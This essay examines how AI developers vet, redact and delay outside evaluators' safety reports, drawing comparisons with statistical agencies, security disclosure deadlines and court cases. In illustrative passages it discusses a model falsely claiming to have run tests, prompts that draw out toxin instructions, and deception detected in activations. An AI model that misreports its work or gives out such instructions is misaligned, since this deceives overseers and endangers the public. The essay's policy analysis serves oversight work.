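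Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to run it and he thought the assessors were credible. But he said it did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI did not mention that pledge and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies had signed in September. Mowshowitz suspected that the company was backing away from the pledge, but hoped the pilot would lead to something stronger.

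He also thought that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. OpenAI says that Goodfire's assessments are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, and that some findings will be published as the collaboration progresses. Hiring specialists to help make a model safer is fine, but if Goodfire published very little, readers couldn't infer from that what it had found.

### The developers' case for review

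The companies' main argument is that an evaluator's report could reveal trade secrets. METR partly accepts this argument, and wrote in the Codex-Max report that it was "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property and valuable for them to be able to share technical details in confidence. Without such a check, developers would show evaluators less.

The facts a developer wants to keep secret are often also the evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A statistical agency can usually merge two districts without changing an economist's conclusion. But if an evaluator concludes that a developer's models are about to improve very quickly because of a new training technique, redacting the technique removes the reason to believe the conclusion.

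ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the November redactions. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised a report with its own analysis.

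This is a serious argument, and a company with no commercial interest might make it too. A rival could copy a method from a public report within weeks. The argument is weaker for withholding a result that doesn't reveal how Anthropic achieved it. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have removed as much for safety alone, because the commercial and safety reasons support the same redactions. METR has seen the missing evidence and could form a view on this.

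Anthropic also wants to keep some information from people who would misuse it. This concern applies most clearly to biological weapons and unpatched security flaws, where one careless paragraph could do harm, but it is hard to apply to a finding that a company ignored its own safety procedure.

Another worry is that evaluators will pass a developer's secrets to its rivals. METR tests models for several companies, and a member of an embedded team may learn more about a developer's plans than many of its employees know. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having a developer's staff observe embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

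Having a colleague present when evaluators interview employees, or confining an evaluator to one developer, would reduce the risk of leaks, but both have drawbacks. Employees will say less about their managers in front of a colleague. An evaluator confined to one developer can't compare it with others and becomes more dependent on it. Anthropic instead separated the embedded METR team from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. Anthropic also withheld the model architecture, though Clubic reports that it generally tries to share this after internal approval when the question justifies it. These measures protect secrets by restricting who has access and what they can see, and they give Anthropic no further power over the report.

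Anthropic says it requires approval of newcomers' reports because newcomers are still learning how its models operate and establishing a working relationship. A newcomer may well misread an unfamiliar system or fail to notice a trade secret, but a right to comment and a narrow right to redact deal with those risks, as with the ministry's records. The middle tier already allows redaction without requiring approval, so approval seems to add only the power to refuse a report that contains no secrets.

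Anthropic compares embedded evaluation to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank does not choose its examiner or decide how much the examiner may report.

### The agreements compared

None of the published terms describes giving an evaluator a copy of the model weights. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by sending it requests, and is now sampling from checkpoints at OpenAI, which also means querying a model that the developer runs. At Anthropic, METR has broad access to internal systems but not to the architecture. Goodfire's access comes closest to having the weights, because analysing a model's internals means reading the numbers inside it as it runs. But its researchers do this as embedded staff, and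 OpenAI's description doesn't mention a copy leaving the company.

| Agreement | Access | Developer's strongest power | Grounds | What readers can learn about removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2025 | Requests to the model, reasoning traces, OpenAI's assurances | Refusal of conclusions that rest on non-public information | Confidentiality, by informal understanding | METR said that no conclusion changed |
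| METR on Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025–26 | Fuller versions of the reports | Redaction of Anthropic's own reports | Reasons that Anthropic states publicly | METR judges the redactions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Non-public information | Redaction and silent exit | Non-public information | METR admitted omitting some unflattering claims, but an exit would stay hidden |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Code, documents and some staff | Redaction of a broad summary | Sensitive information | The researchers could not independently disclose redactions |
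| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Transcripts and six days on site | Redaction | Non-public information | They described the changes they made after OpenAI's feedback |
| METR on Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data and staff interviews | Redaction | Any non-public information | METR said most of its best evidence was missing and listed what it could |
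| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to that of an employee, without architecture | Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | METR may publicly dispute a redaction |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, from October 2026 | One chapter of a risk report | Refusal | Evaluator is new to the work | Anthropic announced the review, so its absence would show |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Agreed models, data and employees | Redaction, and control over the use of interviews | Confidentiality, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo may explain what is missing and how much it matters |

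## Can a confidentiality-only check work for research on model weights?

AI developers usually reserve the right to remove confidential information from evaluators' reports, but few of the published agreements explain what makes information about a model confidential. Statistical agencies have an easier job, because their checkers can ask whether a table would identify anyone. A developer's checkers need to ask whether an output would help somebody copy the model, learn a secret the developer named in advance, find out something about a person, or cause harm.

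### What a developer can protect

The weights are the most valuable secret. A company can change or withdraw a model it offers through an online service, but it can't get the weights back once someone else has obtained them. Anyone who has the weights can copy and examine them without limit, as Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026).

Developers also withhold details about how they built a model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), dataset and training method. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) write in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that developers usually keep such details secret because of competition and because knowing more about a model makes it easier to attack. Both reasons are legitimate, but the details OpenAI withheld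 include much of what an evaluator would need to explain why a model is dangerous.

A model may also have memorised personal data. European data protection authorities treat a model trained on such data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting anyone's personal data from it is insignificant. Brännvall and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether the weights themselves count as personal data, since Hamburg's authority holds that large language models don't store personal data. But nobody disputes that a transcript containing a stranger's home address is personal data.

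Keeping two other kinds of secret protects the public as well as the developer. A model may produce dangerous instructions, such as a workable method for making a toxin. An evaluator may discover a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed, such as a way past the model's safeguards.

A low safety score doesn't belong in any of these categories, and neither does evidence that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

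### What access to the weights adds

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for evaluators:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send it questions and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning | Little |
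| AL2, "grey-box" | See some of its internal numbers and train it further on their own examples | A substantial amount |
| AL3, "white-box" | See and change its internal states, and control how further training works | Nearly everything relevant |

Evaluators at AL1 can miss rare behaviour. If a model answers a question with a dangerous word once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. At AL2, she can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, so she finds the dangerous word without waiting for the model to produce it.

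Further training also shows what a model could do if somebody removed its reluctance to help. At AL3, evaluators can look for signs of deception in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which altering a model's internals uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed.

Deeper access also gives evaluators more to leak. But even AL3 doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights, because evaluators can run their tools on the developer's servers or at its offices. The checker then only has to review what the evaluators want to take away.

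### Sorting the outputs

Suppose an evaluator with AL3 access finds that a model claims to have run tests it never ran in 12% of coding tasks. She wants to publish that figure, some transcripts, a file of activations and a version of the model that she has trained to stop lying. A checker could sort her outputs like this:

| Treatment | Outputs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release without review | Scores, failure rates, conclusions | They describe behaviour and are too brief to copy anything |
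| Check first | Activations, transcripts, altered models | The risk depends on the content and the amount |
| Withhold | Weights, working instructions for causing harm, methods of exploiting an unfixed weakness, personal data | Publication itself does the damage |

The 12% figure should be released immediately. A rival could not learn from it how the developer built the model, and an attacker could not use it. If the enclave's rules require a check on everything, software can confirm that the file contains only summary figures, much as Statistics Norway's software clears tables. The developer has more reason to dislike this figure than any other output, and nobody there needs to approve it.

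This treatment covers only figures that summarise many answers. The raw probabilities the model computes for each word should be treated like the activations, because someone with enough of them can work out details of the model's design.

Releasing conclusions without review is more controversial, since even a sentence can contain a trade secret. The evaluator should therefore separate the claim ("the model often lies about its tests") from any confidential evidence for it, and submit only the evidence for review. A developer may also object that rivals could learn what is coming from a score for an unreleased model. This is a reason to agree on a publication date before testing starts, because a developer that has already seen the score can use the same objection to hide a bad result.

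Activations need a check because large numbers of them can expose the model. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a system that shows a client all of a model's intermediate activations, and concedes that a determined client could extract the model even if its weights never left the server. A chart of average activations poses much less risk than the full set.

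Most transcripts are harmless, but one may contain a working recipe for a weapon, a stranger's phone number or the developer's private instructions to the model. A large collection can also help a rival train an imitation of the model. Brännvall and colleagues cite a developer's report of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

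The altered model is the hardest output for a checker to rule on. If the evaluator has retrained the whole model, her version contains nearly everything in the original, so it must stay inside too. But some training methods save the changes in a small separate file, which is of little use without the original weights. A checker could release that file, and another evaluator with access to the model could use it to repeat the experiment.

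The checker can make all these decisions without reading the evaluator's report, just as a statistical checker can work from the tables alone.

### What data services do with trained models

Data services face a related problem when a researcher trains a model on confidential records and wants to export it. In their case, the people in the records need protection because the model might reveal their identities.

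Some services refuse all requests to export trained models. UK LLC, which holds data from long-running British health studies, doesn't let researchers export any AI model, though it keeps the policy under review. Genomics England's *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* also bars exporting trained models, but it lets researchers export test statistics and a model's outputs if these meet the ordinary rules for release. An AI developer could apply almost the same rule to its own model.

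*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) points out that a ban on exporting models harms science, because other researchers can't reproduce a result without the model behind it. Eastern England SDE (2026), a secure environment for health data, instead tells researchers how to assess a model's privacy risks before exporting it. The framework in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, assigns responsibilities from the design of a project onwards, so that researchers learn about the problem before they ask to export the model.

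Green and colleagues say in their 2024 guide that specialists largely agree on which models are definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but that most models fall into a very large area of "it depends". The risk depends partly on how people will use the model. A service that limits and monitors requests for predictions presents less risk than a file that its owner can query without limit. Green and colleagues advise researchers to talk to the data service's machine learning specialists early, and they advise services without such specialists to seek help from services that have them.

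Checkers can test a model by attacking it. One common attack uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A successful attack reveals a leak, but a failed one doesn't prove the model is safe, because the attack may have been too weak.

Brännvall and colleagues give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 records that were in the training data, the checker should expect one flag even if the model leaks nothing. A few more flags wouldn't stand out, so the test could miss a leak affecting several people. An average can also hide a serious risk to one unusual patient. Brännvall and colleagues recommend that testers first try a method on models with known leaks, then report how small a leak it can detect.

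This is much less certain than checking whether a statistic is based on at least ten people, so an evaluator and a developer would need to agree in advance on the test and the acceptable result.

### How much of a model fits in one file

Copying the weights takes a lot of space, which gives the checker one very simple protection. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes:

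1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes

A 10-megabyte output could therefore hold at most 0.0005% of the model, and an evaluator would need 200,000 such files to copy the whole model. Companies often store parameters less precisely to save space. At half a byte per parameter, the model would shrink to 500 gigabytes, but a 10-megabyte file would still hold only 0.002% of it.

The limit also has to apply to the evaluator's total. A limit on each file alone would only slow down a patient thief.

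A cap also works well against bulk exports of activations. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token (a word or part of one), would produce a million numbers, or 2 megabytes, for every token it reads. Five tokens would reach the 10-megabyte cap, and a 1,000-token conversation would produce 2 gigabytes. An evaluator could still publish averages or a small sample.

Imitating a model takes far less data than copying its weights. If an exchange is 2 kilobytes, 10 megabytes can hold 5,000 exchanges. That is a tiny share of the 16 million in the reported campaigns, but a few thousand well-chosen examples might still help a rival with a narrow task, so transcripts need a check in addition to a size limit.

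A size cap does little to help data services, because their researchers may train small models. A complete model with five million parameters can fit in ten megabytes.

A cap does not protect a secret that fits in one line. A developer's training compute, for example, is a single number that an evaluator could type out or remember. The activations in the example would reveal another secret, the model's width, to anyone who counted the 10,000 numbers from one layer. To protect facts like these, the developer has to tell the checker which ones are secret. It should do this before the results arrive, because otherwise it could call any awkward finding a trade secret.

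### What Carlini and colleagues kept back

Carlini and colleagues had to decide what to do with a one-line secret of this kind. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, and one worked at OpenAI. They showed that an outsider could recover part of a commercial model by sending it ordinary queries and analysing the replies. They recovered the entire last layer of two old OpenAI models for under $20.

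"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) describes an attack that recovers some of a model's weights through its public API. Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models, checked the results with the company and then deleted the extracted data. Before publication, they told every service they knew to be vulnerable, as well as several popular ones that weren't. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

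The paper explains the method, its cost and possible defences. It also gives the widths of three OpenAI models (1,024, 2,048 and 1,536), because the company had retired the models and disclosure could no longer do harm. The researchers also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They left those numbers out and told readers they had done so at OpenAI's request.

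Readers lost very little from this redaction. The paper's main claim was that the attack worked on a model in current use, and OpenAI's confirmation supported that claim without revealing the number. The confirmation is also credible, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product.

However, the team attacked only models it had permission to attack. A developer that feared the result could have refused, leaving no results to redact. OpenAI also benefited from the research by learning about a flaw it could fix. A company gains less from a report that its managers ignored a warning, so OpenAI's cooperation here doesn't show that it would accept such a report as readily.

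### Canada's advice to evaluators

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED), gives broader advice on what evaluators should withhold. The institute wrote it for a series by an international network of government institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British AISI's account of the network's meeting in Seoul, describes the post as a case for maximum transparency.

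Evaluators should by default disclose as much as they can, including their purpose, methods, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The post names three things they may need to withhold:

- test datasets with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons
- findings from attacks on the model that would help somebody misuse it
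- test questions that could end up in a later model's training data and spoil the test

Evaluators can still explain how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps publish invented examples. How much detail they share should depend on the audience. The public needs enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments may see more under suitable controls, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

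ISED's list shows that evaluators have their own reasons to withhold material, even if no developer asks them to. The list doesn't include trade secrets or reputation, but it is advice for evaluators, so the omission doesn't show that developers have no right to protect their secrets.

A researcher may need to withhold her test questions from the developer. If a draft includes them, the company could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model would then score well without being any safer. A developer can check a report for its own secrets without seeing the whole test.

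Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried to protect both sides by running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite against private test questions inside an enclave that encrypts everything in its memory. This let them run the test without giving the evaluators the weights or Google the questions. Both sides have to approve the code before it runs and agree beforehand on who gets the results.

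The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. They knowingly accepted that they couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model, and they relied on Google's own services to confirm that the enclave was running the right software.

### When the secret is the evidence

These checks work best when the secret is incidental to the finding, like the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, but sometimes the secret is the main evidence for the finding. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a developer's next model will probably be able to help people make biological weapons. Her main reason is that the company is training it with eight times as much compute as its last model, and she thinks more than five times would be enough. The company considers the eightfold figure a trade secret, and it may be right.

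She could publish the conclusion without the figure and say that confidential evidence supports it. This would warn the public and keep the secret, but other experts couldn't check for mistakes, such as counting some of the computers twice or setting her threshold of five far too low. METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic put readers in much the same position.

If a researcher writes that compute has risen "between five and ten times", other experts can argue about whether a fivefold increase is enough, and rivals still don't learn the exact figure. The range has to be narrow enough to support her conclusion. "Between two and twenty times" protects the secret better, but it leaves open whether the increase has passed the threshold her conclusion depends on. "More than five times" would serve her purpose as well as the exact figure.

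Ranges only work for quantities, though. If the danger comes from a new training method, the evaluator can't publish half of the method. She could describe its effect, for example that it makes training much cheaper, but readers would have to trust her about the rest.

A third party who has seen the evidence could confirm it. The simplest confirmation is a yes-or-no statement. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, saying that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR learned more from this than it would have from silence, but OpenAI was vouching for itself. A company is more convincing when it confirms its own weakness, as OpenAI did for Carlini's team, than when it offers reassurance. Confirmation of a disputed warning should come from somebody whom neither the developer nor the evaluator pays, such as a government institute.

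An enclave could also answer the question without showing anyone the figure. Trask and colleagues use the classic example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends their balance to a program that both have inspected. The program reports who has more and then deletes the data. Similarly, a program could take the developer's compute figures and report only whether the increase was above five.

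Such a program can't tell whether the figures it is given are true, so somebody would still have to check the developer's records. Answering too many questions would also reveal the secret. Ten yes-or-no answers can pick out one value from 1,024 possibilities, because each answer can halve the number that remain. The two sides should therefore agree on a few questions before the program runs.

The best choice for the compute figure is to publish the conclusion with "more than five times" and have an independent body confirm the figure from the records. For a secret training method, the independent body would have to examine the method. In both cases, it should also say whether the evidence supports the conclusion, because even an accurate figure may not justify alarm. If the developer refuses to let anyone else see the evidence, the evaluator should still be able to publish the conclusion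 alone and explain why the evidence is missing.

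## When is it justified to delay a finding?

A developer may accept that an evaluator will publish her conclusion but still ask her to wait. Whether she should agree depends on what the developer would do with the time. It might apply for a patent, check her draft for trade secrets, or fix a weakness that readers could exploit. These reasons can justify a wait of weeks or even months, because publishing too early can rule out a patent, reveal a trade secret or help a criminal, and nobody can undo that. If the developer only wants to prepare a public response, it needs little more than the week's notice METR gave companies before its *Frontier Risk Report*, because it can still respond after publication.

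### Patents and secrets

In many countries an inventor can't patent something that has already appeared in print. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), a policy last revised in 2016, lets a sponsor delay publication by up to 90 days for patenting or for the sponsor's comments on the manuscript. The policy allows this delay only if nobody has reason to expect at the outset that the sponsor will try to suppress the work or impose substantive changes.

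Ninety days is more than a sponsor needs to comment on a manuscript, which can be read in an afternoon. The University of Oregon extends its 60-day limit to 90 days only if there is intellectual property to protect.

Stanford allows longer delays in some cases. When several hospitals run a trial together, a joint publication committee can hold back results for up to 24 months after the last site finishes. A dean can approve other long delays, but the request must state when the researcher will be free to publish unconditionally. Staff may not put a student on a project if such a delay could hold up a thesis.

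The policy has a separate rule for anyone who gives a researcher confidential information, which would include a data holder that provides records but no money. The data holder may check whether the draft reveals that information. In return, it must promise to review the draft quickly, to obstruct publication for no other reason, and to identify the specific sentences it objects to. This last promise would be very useful to the economist studying the retraining scheme, because the ministry's reviewer would have to point to a sentence that exposes somebody and couldn't spend three months objecting to the paper's tone.

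Universities lose access to some data because of such rules. Alvin Roth, a Stanford economist, wrote in *Data use agreements, and university research policies regarding restrictions on publication* (2021) that several organisations had sent him agreements since the start of that year, and that he had declined their data more than once because the restrictions on publication conflicted with Stanford's policy. He doesn't describe the terms, so some organisations may have wanted a veto and not just a delay. Roth also quotes a *Science* article by Michelle Mello and colleagues, who found that publication rights caused fewer disputes than privacy or liability, but that these disputes were a serious problem when they arose. They urged universities not to give way on publication rights.

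### Repairing a weakness

Security researchers usually report a software flaw to the vendor privately and hold back the details while it prepares a patch. They call this coordinated disclosure, and they have argued for decades about who should set the publication date.

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. For over a decade, its researchers let vendors choose the publication date, and Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the team's *90+30 policy*, a vendor now has 90 days to release a patch. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the patch. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes on day 77. If there is no patch, the team publishes on day 90, though it may grant 14 more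 days to a vendor that is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

By July 2025, Project Zero had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch. Vendors had fixed the other 95.5% in time. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

A vendor gains less by stalling when the publication date is fixed. While the vendor controls the date, it loses almost nothing by waiting another week, because its customers don't know about the flaw and its engineers have other work. If the date is fixed and the vendor misses it, customers learn of a flaw it hasn't patched. The vendor can't delay publication by arguing, since the researchers don't need its consent. Project Zero also publishes the details if a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, which happened with 14 of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021, according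 to Schoen (2022).

These figures come from Google, which gives no comparable percentage for the years before the deadline. Vendors may also have improved for other reasons. Google concedes that some vendors fix flaws reported by Project Zero before those reported by other researchers.

One reason to delay a finding is that publishing an unpatched flaw can endanger users. Project Zero says it rarely has to do this. It also argues that one flaw is usually only part of an attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. The team has made exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that it held back for 216 days.

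The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which passes reports from researchers to vendors, sets a shorter deadline. Since October 2000, its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has committed it to publishing after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. The centre may negotiate another date, and it shortens the wait for serious threats or extends it if a repair requires changes to an industry standard. It also publishes the vendor's statement, even if the vendor disputes the centre's assessment.

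Researchers can hold back the details of a flaw without hiding that it exists. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero publishes the vendor's name, the product and the date the deadline expires about a week after reporting a flaw. He calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It is meant to let companies that build on the vendor's product ask for the patch and prepare to pass it on.

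### Two companies that went to court

In March 2008, a group led by Bart Jacobs at Radboud University showed that the Mifare Classic chip, used in Dutch public transport cards and London's Oyster card, was insecure. Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) says that it immediately told the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, in confidence. In June it sent NXP the paper, which was due to appear in October.

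NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop publication. Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008) reports that the court temporarily barred the researchers from speaking while it considered the case, and that NXP refused the university's offer to let an arbitrator choose the publication date.

NXP had a reasonable argument for delay. One of its executives told Tech Monitor that software companies can issue a patch immediately but chip makers cannot. NXP expected some customers to need years to change their systems. This also weakened its case, because waiting for all of them would have kept the finding from the public for years.

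The judge ruled for the university on 18 July, as the digital rights group EDRi reports in *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*. He held that a ban would have violated the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows restrictions only for a convincingly demonstrated, pressing social need. He found that the researchers had acted with due care and that publication would help people protect themselves. He attributed any damage to NXP's decision to make a defective chip. That is too simple, because a thief who copies a card may need both the defective chip and the article. But NXP had already had four months' notice and would have almost three more before publication.

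Five years later, Volkswagen won a similar case in London. Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege had found a weakness in Megamos Crypto, a system that stops a car from starting without the right key. They told the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper. This was longer than the customary notice, which Communications of the ACM (2013) gives as six weeks for software and six months for hardware. But Volkswagen was two companies further down the supply chain and learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. An announcement like the one in Project Zero's trial might have alerted Volkswagen months earlier.

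Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction on 25 June. *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a post on a motor law blog, explains his reasoning. English courts should be "exceedingly slow" to restrain publication before a trial unless the claimant will probably win. He thought Volkswagen probably would, because the researchers had obtained the secret algorithm from a €1,000 Bulgarian program of "murky" origin and had made little effort to find out whether the program's makers had acquired the algorithm legitimately. He decided that the risk of a wave of car theft outweighed academic freedom, and said he wasn't acting merely to save Volkswagen from embarrassment.

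Volkswagen had wanted the authors to redact the paper, and the injunction applied only to the unredacted version. But the University of Birmingham, where Garcia worked, then deferred the paper "in any form" while it took advice, according to ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security*. Verdult still spoke at the conference but couldn't discuss the flaw. The paper didn't appear until 2015.

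Ross Anderson, a security professor at Cambridge, objected that criminals would carry on as before while honest people wouldn't know what was wrong. The blog's author replied that Volkswagen and the algorithm's owner knew about the weakness and could fix it. But Anderson had a point, because anyone could buy the Bulgarian program, and a driver who knew of the weakness could at least have fitted a steering lock. Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper* (2013) adds that detailed accounts of failures teach other designers what to avoid.

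Both groups had given long notice, so the different results had more to do with how each judge weighed the dangers and, in London, with where the secret had come from. That last factor is worrying for AI evaluators, because they often get information directly from the developer after promising to keep it confidential. This gives the developer a much clearer claim than Volkswagen had in the London case, so an evaluator would be unwise to rely on a court to protect her from a bad contract.

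### Ninety days in AI

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how long a model stays at the top of its capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the leading model kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. The delays used elsewhere look long by comparison:

| Delay | Example | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
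| 7 days | METR's courtesy draft | 14% |
| 30 days | TikTok's advance copy | 61% |
| 45 days | CERT/CC's deadline | 92% |
| 90 days | Stanford's limit, Project Zero's deadline | 184% |

If an evaluator finishes her report on the day a leading model comes out, another model will usually have overtaken that model by the end of a 90-day delay. A 30-day delay would cover about three-fifths of the time a leading model typically stays ahead.

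Customers may keep using a model for a year after another overtakes it, and its successor may have the same faults, so a delayed report is still worth reading. But people make some of the most important decisions early, such as whether to let the model handle their work. By the time they read the report, they may have built their business around the model.

AI developers can also repair some weaknesses faster than NXP could. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter in days, though retraining the model may take much longer. If it has released the weights, it can't recall the copies, so a delay can only give other people time to prepare.

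### Two findings about a model

Suppose the evaluator who found that a model falsely claimed to have run tests in 60 of 500 coding tasks (12%) also finds a set of prompts that makes the model give working instructions for a toxin in eight out of ten attempts.

She should hold back the prompts. Project Zero can argue that attackers would still have to do most of the work, but anybody could paste her prompts into the model. If she waits, though, somebody else may find the same prompts, and the developer has little reason to hurry while nobody knows about them. She could deal with both problems by announcing within a week, without naming the toxin, that she has found a serious way to misuse the model and that the developer has 30 days to fix it. On day 30 she would publish the success rate and say whether the prompts still worked. She would keep the prompts private for as long as they worked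 on any widely used model.

The developer has less to fear from this than from Project Zero's deadline, because the details stay secret. But few companies would want to explain to customers why their model was still giving out instructions for a toxin a month after they learned of the problem.

The 12% figure would not help an attacker, but a programmer who knew about it could protect himself immediately by running the tests himself.

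The developer's best argument for delay is that a surprising result may be wrong. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model falsely claimed to have run tests in 60 of 500 tasks, or 12%. However, her software failed to record the test runs in 20 of those 60 tasks. The model's claims were true in those 20, so the real figure is 40 out of 500, or 8%. The developer might notice the error from its own logs when the evaluator couldn't. If she published the 12% figure first, many people would never see the correction.

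This justifies a short check, perhaps two weeks, since the developer can examine 60 transcripts and rerun 500 tasks in days. The developer should get the same two weeks when the result makes its model look good. Otherwise it will look for mistakes only in results that make the model look bad, and mistakes that make the model look honest will go uncorrected. If the two sides still disagree after two weeks, the evaluator can publish her figure with the developer's objection beside it, as CERT/CC does with vendors.

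The developer may also ask the researcher to wait because it is already training a more honest version. She can test that version when it is ready, but programmers are relying on the current one.

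## Which contract terms keep review from becoming censorship?

Whether an evaluator can refuse a developer's request to delay publication depends on a contract she signed before anyone knew the results. Nine terms can protect her. A developer determined to suppress a finding can get around any one of them but would struggle to get around them all.

### A closed list of grounds

A closed list lets the data holder remove only the kinds of information that the contract names. This stops a developer from reading an embarrassing result and only then deciding that it is sensitive.

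A developer can get round the list by defining one of its items very broadly. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, which let them publish non-commercial research if it disclosed no "Confidential Information" and OpenAI approved it in writing. "Confidential Information" included the outputs of unreleased models and any work the evaluator produced by using them, so if an evaluator found before release that a model hid its errors, that finding was confidential. Under a definition like this one, a contract that allows redaction "only for confidentiality" lets the developer redact almost anything. OpenAI has since given Apollo better terms.

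The contract should name each of the developer's secrets and state that the evaluator's own scores and conclusions are never confidential. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio comes close to this. It lets developers point out confidential business information in its drafts, but does not let them conceal a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, and presents these practices as its way of meeting it.

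However, an evaluator's principles don't bind the developer. Anthropic kept the right to approve SecureBio's review of a chapter in Anthropic's risk report. SecureBio may not see this as an exception to its principles, which it wrote for assessments of models, but as a small nonprofit it lacked the bargaining power to insist on them.

A developer could also submit a list of 400 secrets, and a closed list that long would hardly limit what the developer could remove from a paper. A neutral party should review the list before testing starts.

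### Release on a fixed date

*Model Data Use Agreements* (O'Hara, 2020), a chapter in an administrative data handbook from J-PAL, a poverty research centre, offers sample text compiled from successful agreements. Under this text, the researcher sends the data provider an advance copy a set number of days before publication, and the provider may comment and propose changes. If the provider doesn't respond in time, the researcher may publish, so the provider can't block a paper by ignoring it.

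But the ministry could reply on the last day that it "has concerns" and will write again, and the sample text doesn't say what happens then. Under a better clause, only a complete and specific objection would count, and it would hold back only the words it identifies. The clause should also limit any second review to passages that have changed since the first. Otherwise, the ministry could restart the review period with every draft.

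A data holder that misses the deadline can still go to court. In O'Hara's sample text, both sides accept that a breach may cause irreparable harm and that the injured side may seek an injunction. This clause makes sense if a researcher is about to leak medical records. But a ministry could also use it against a paper that it merely claims reveals confidential data, and the Volkswagen case showed how long a temporary injunction can last.

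### Written reasons and a neutral referee

If the developer wants something removed, it should have to quote the words (as Stanford already requires), say which ground applies, and explain how publishing the words would do harm. This leaves a record, which makes it riskier to claim a trade secret that doesn't exist.

A developer required to give reasons could simply write "commercially sensitive" for each objection. To prevent this, the contract can require the developer to explain how publishing the sentence could plausibly cause harm, the same test Ritchie sets for statistical checkers. The developer could still invent an explanation that outsiders can't check, so someone with access to the secret has to judge it.

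Under O'Hara's sample text, if the parties can't resolve a disagreement about the agreement's meaning within 30 days, it goes to "higher officials" on each side. For the economist, that would probably mean her dean arguing with a senior civil servant. Neither is neutral, and nothing requires them to reach a decision.

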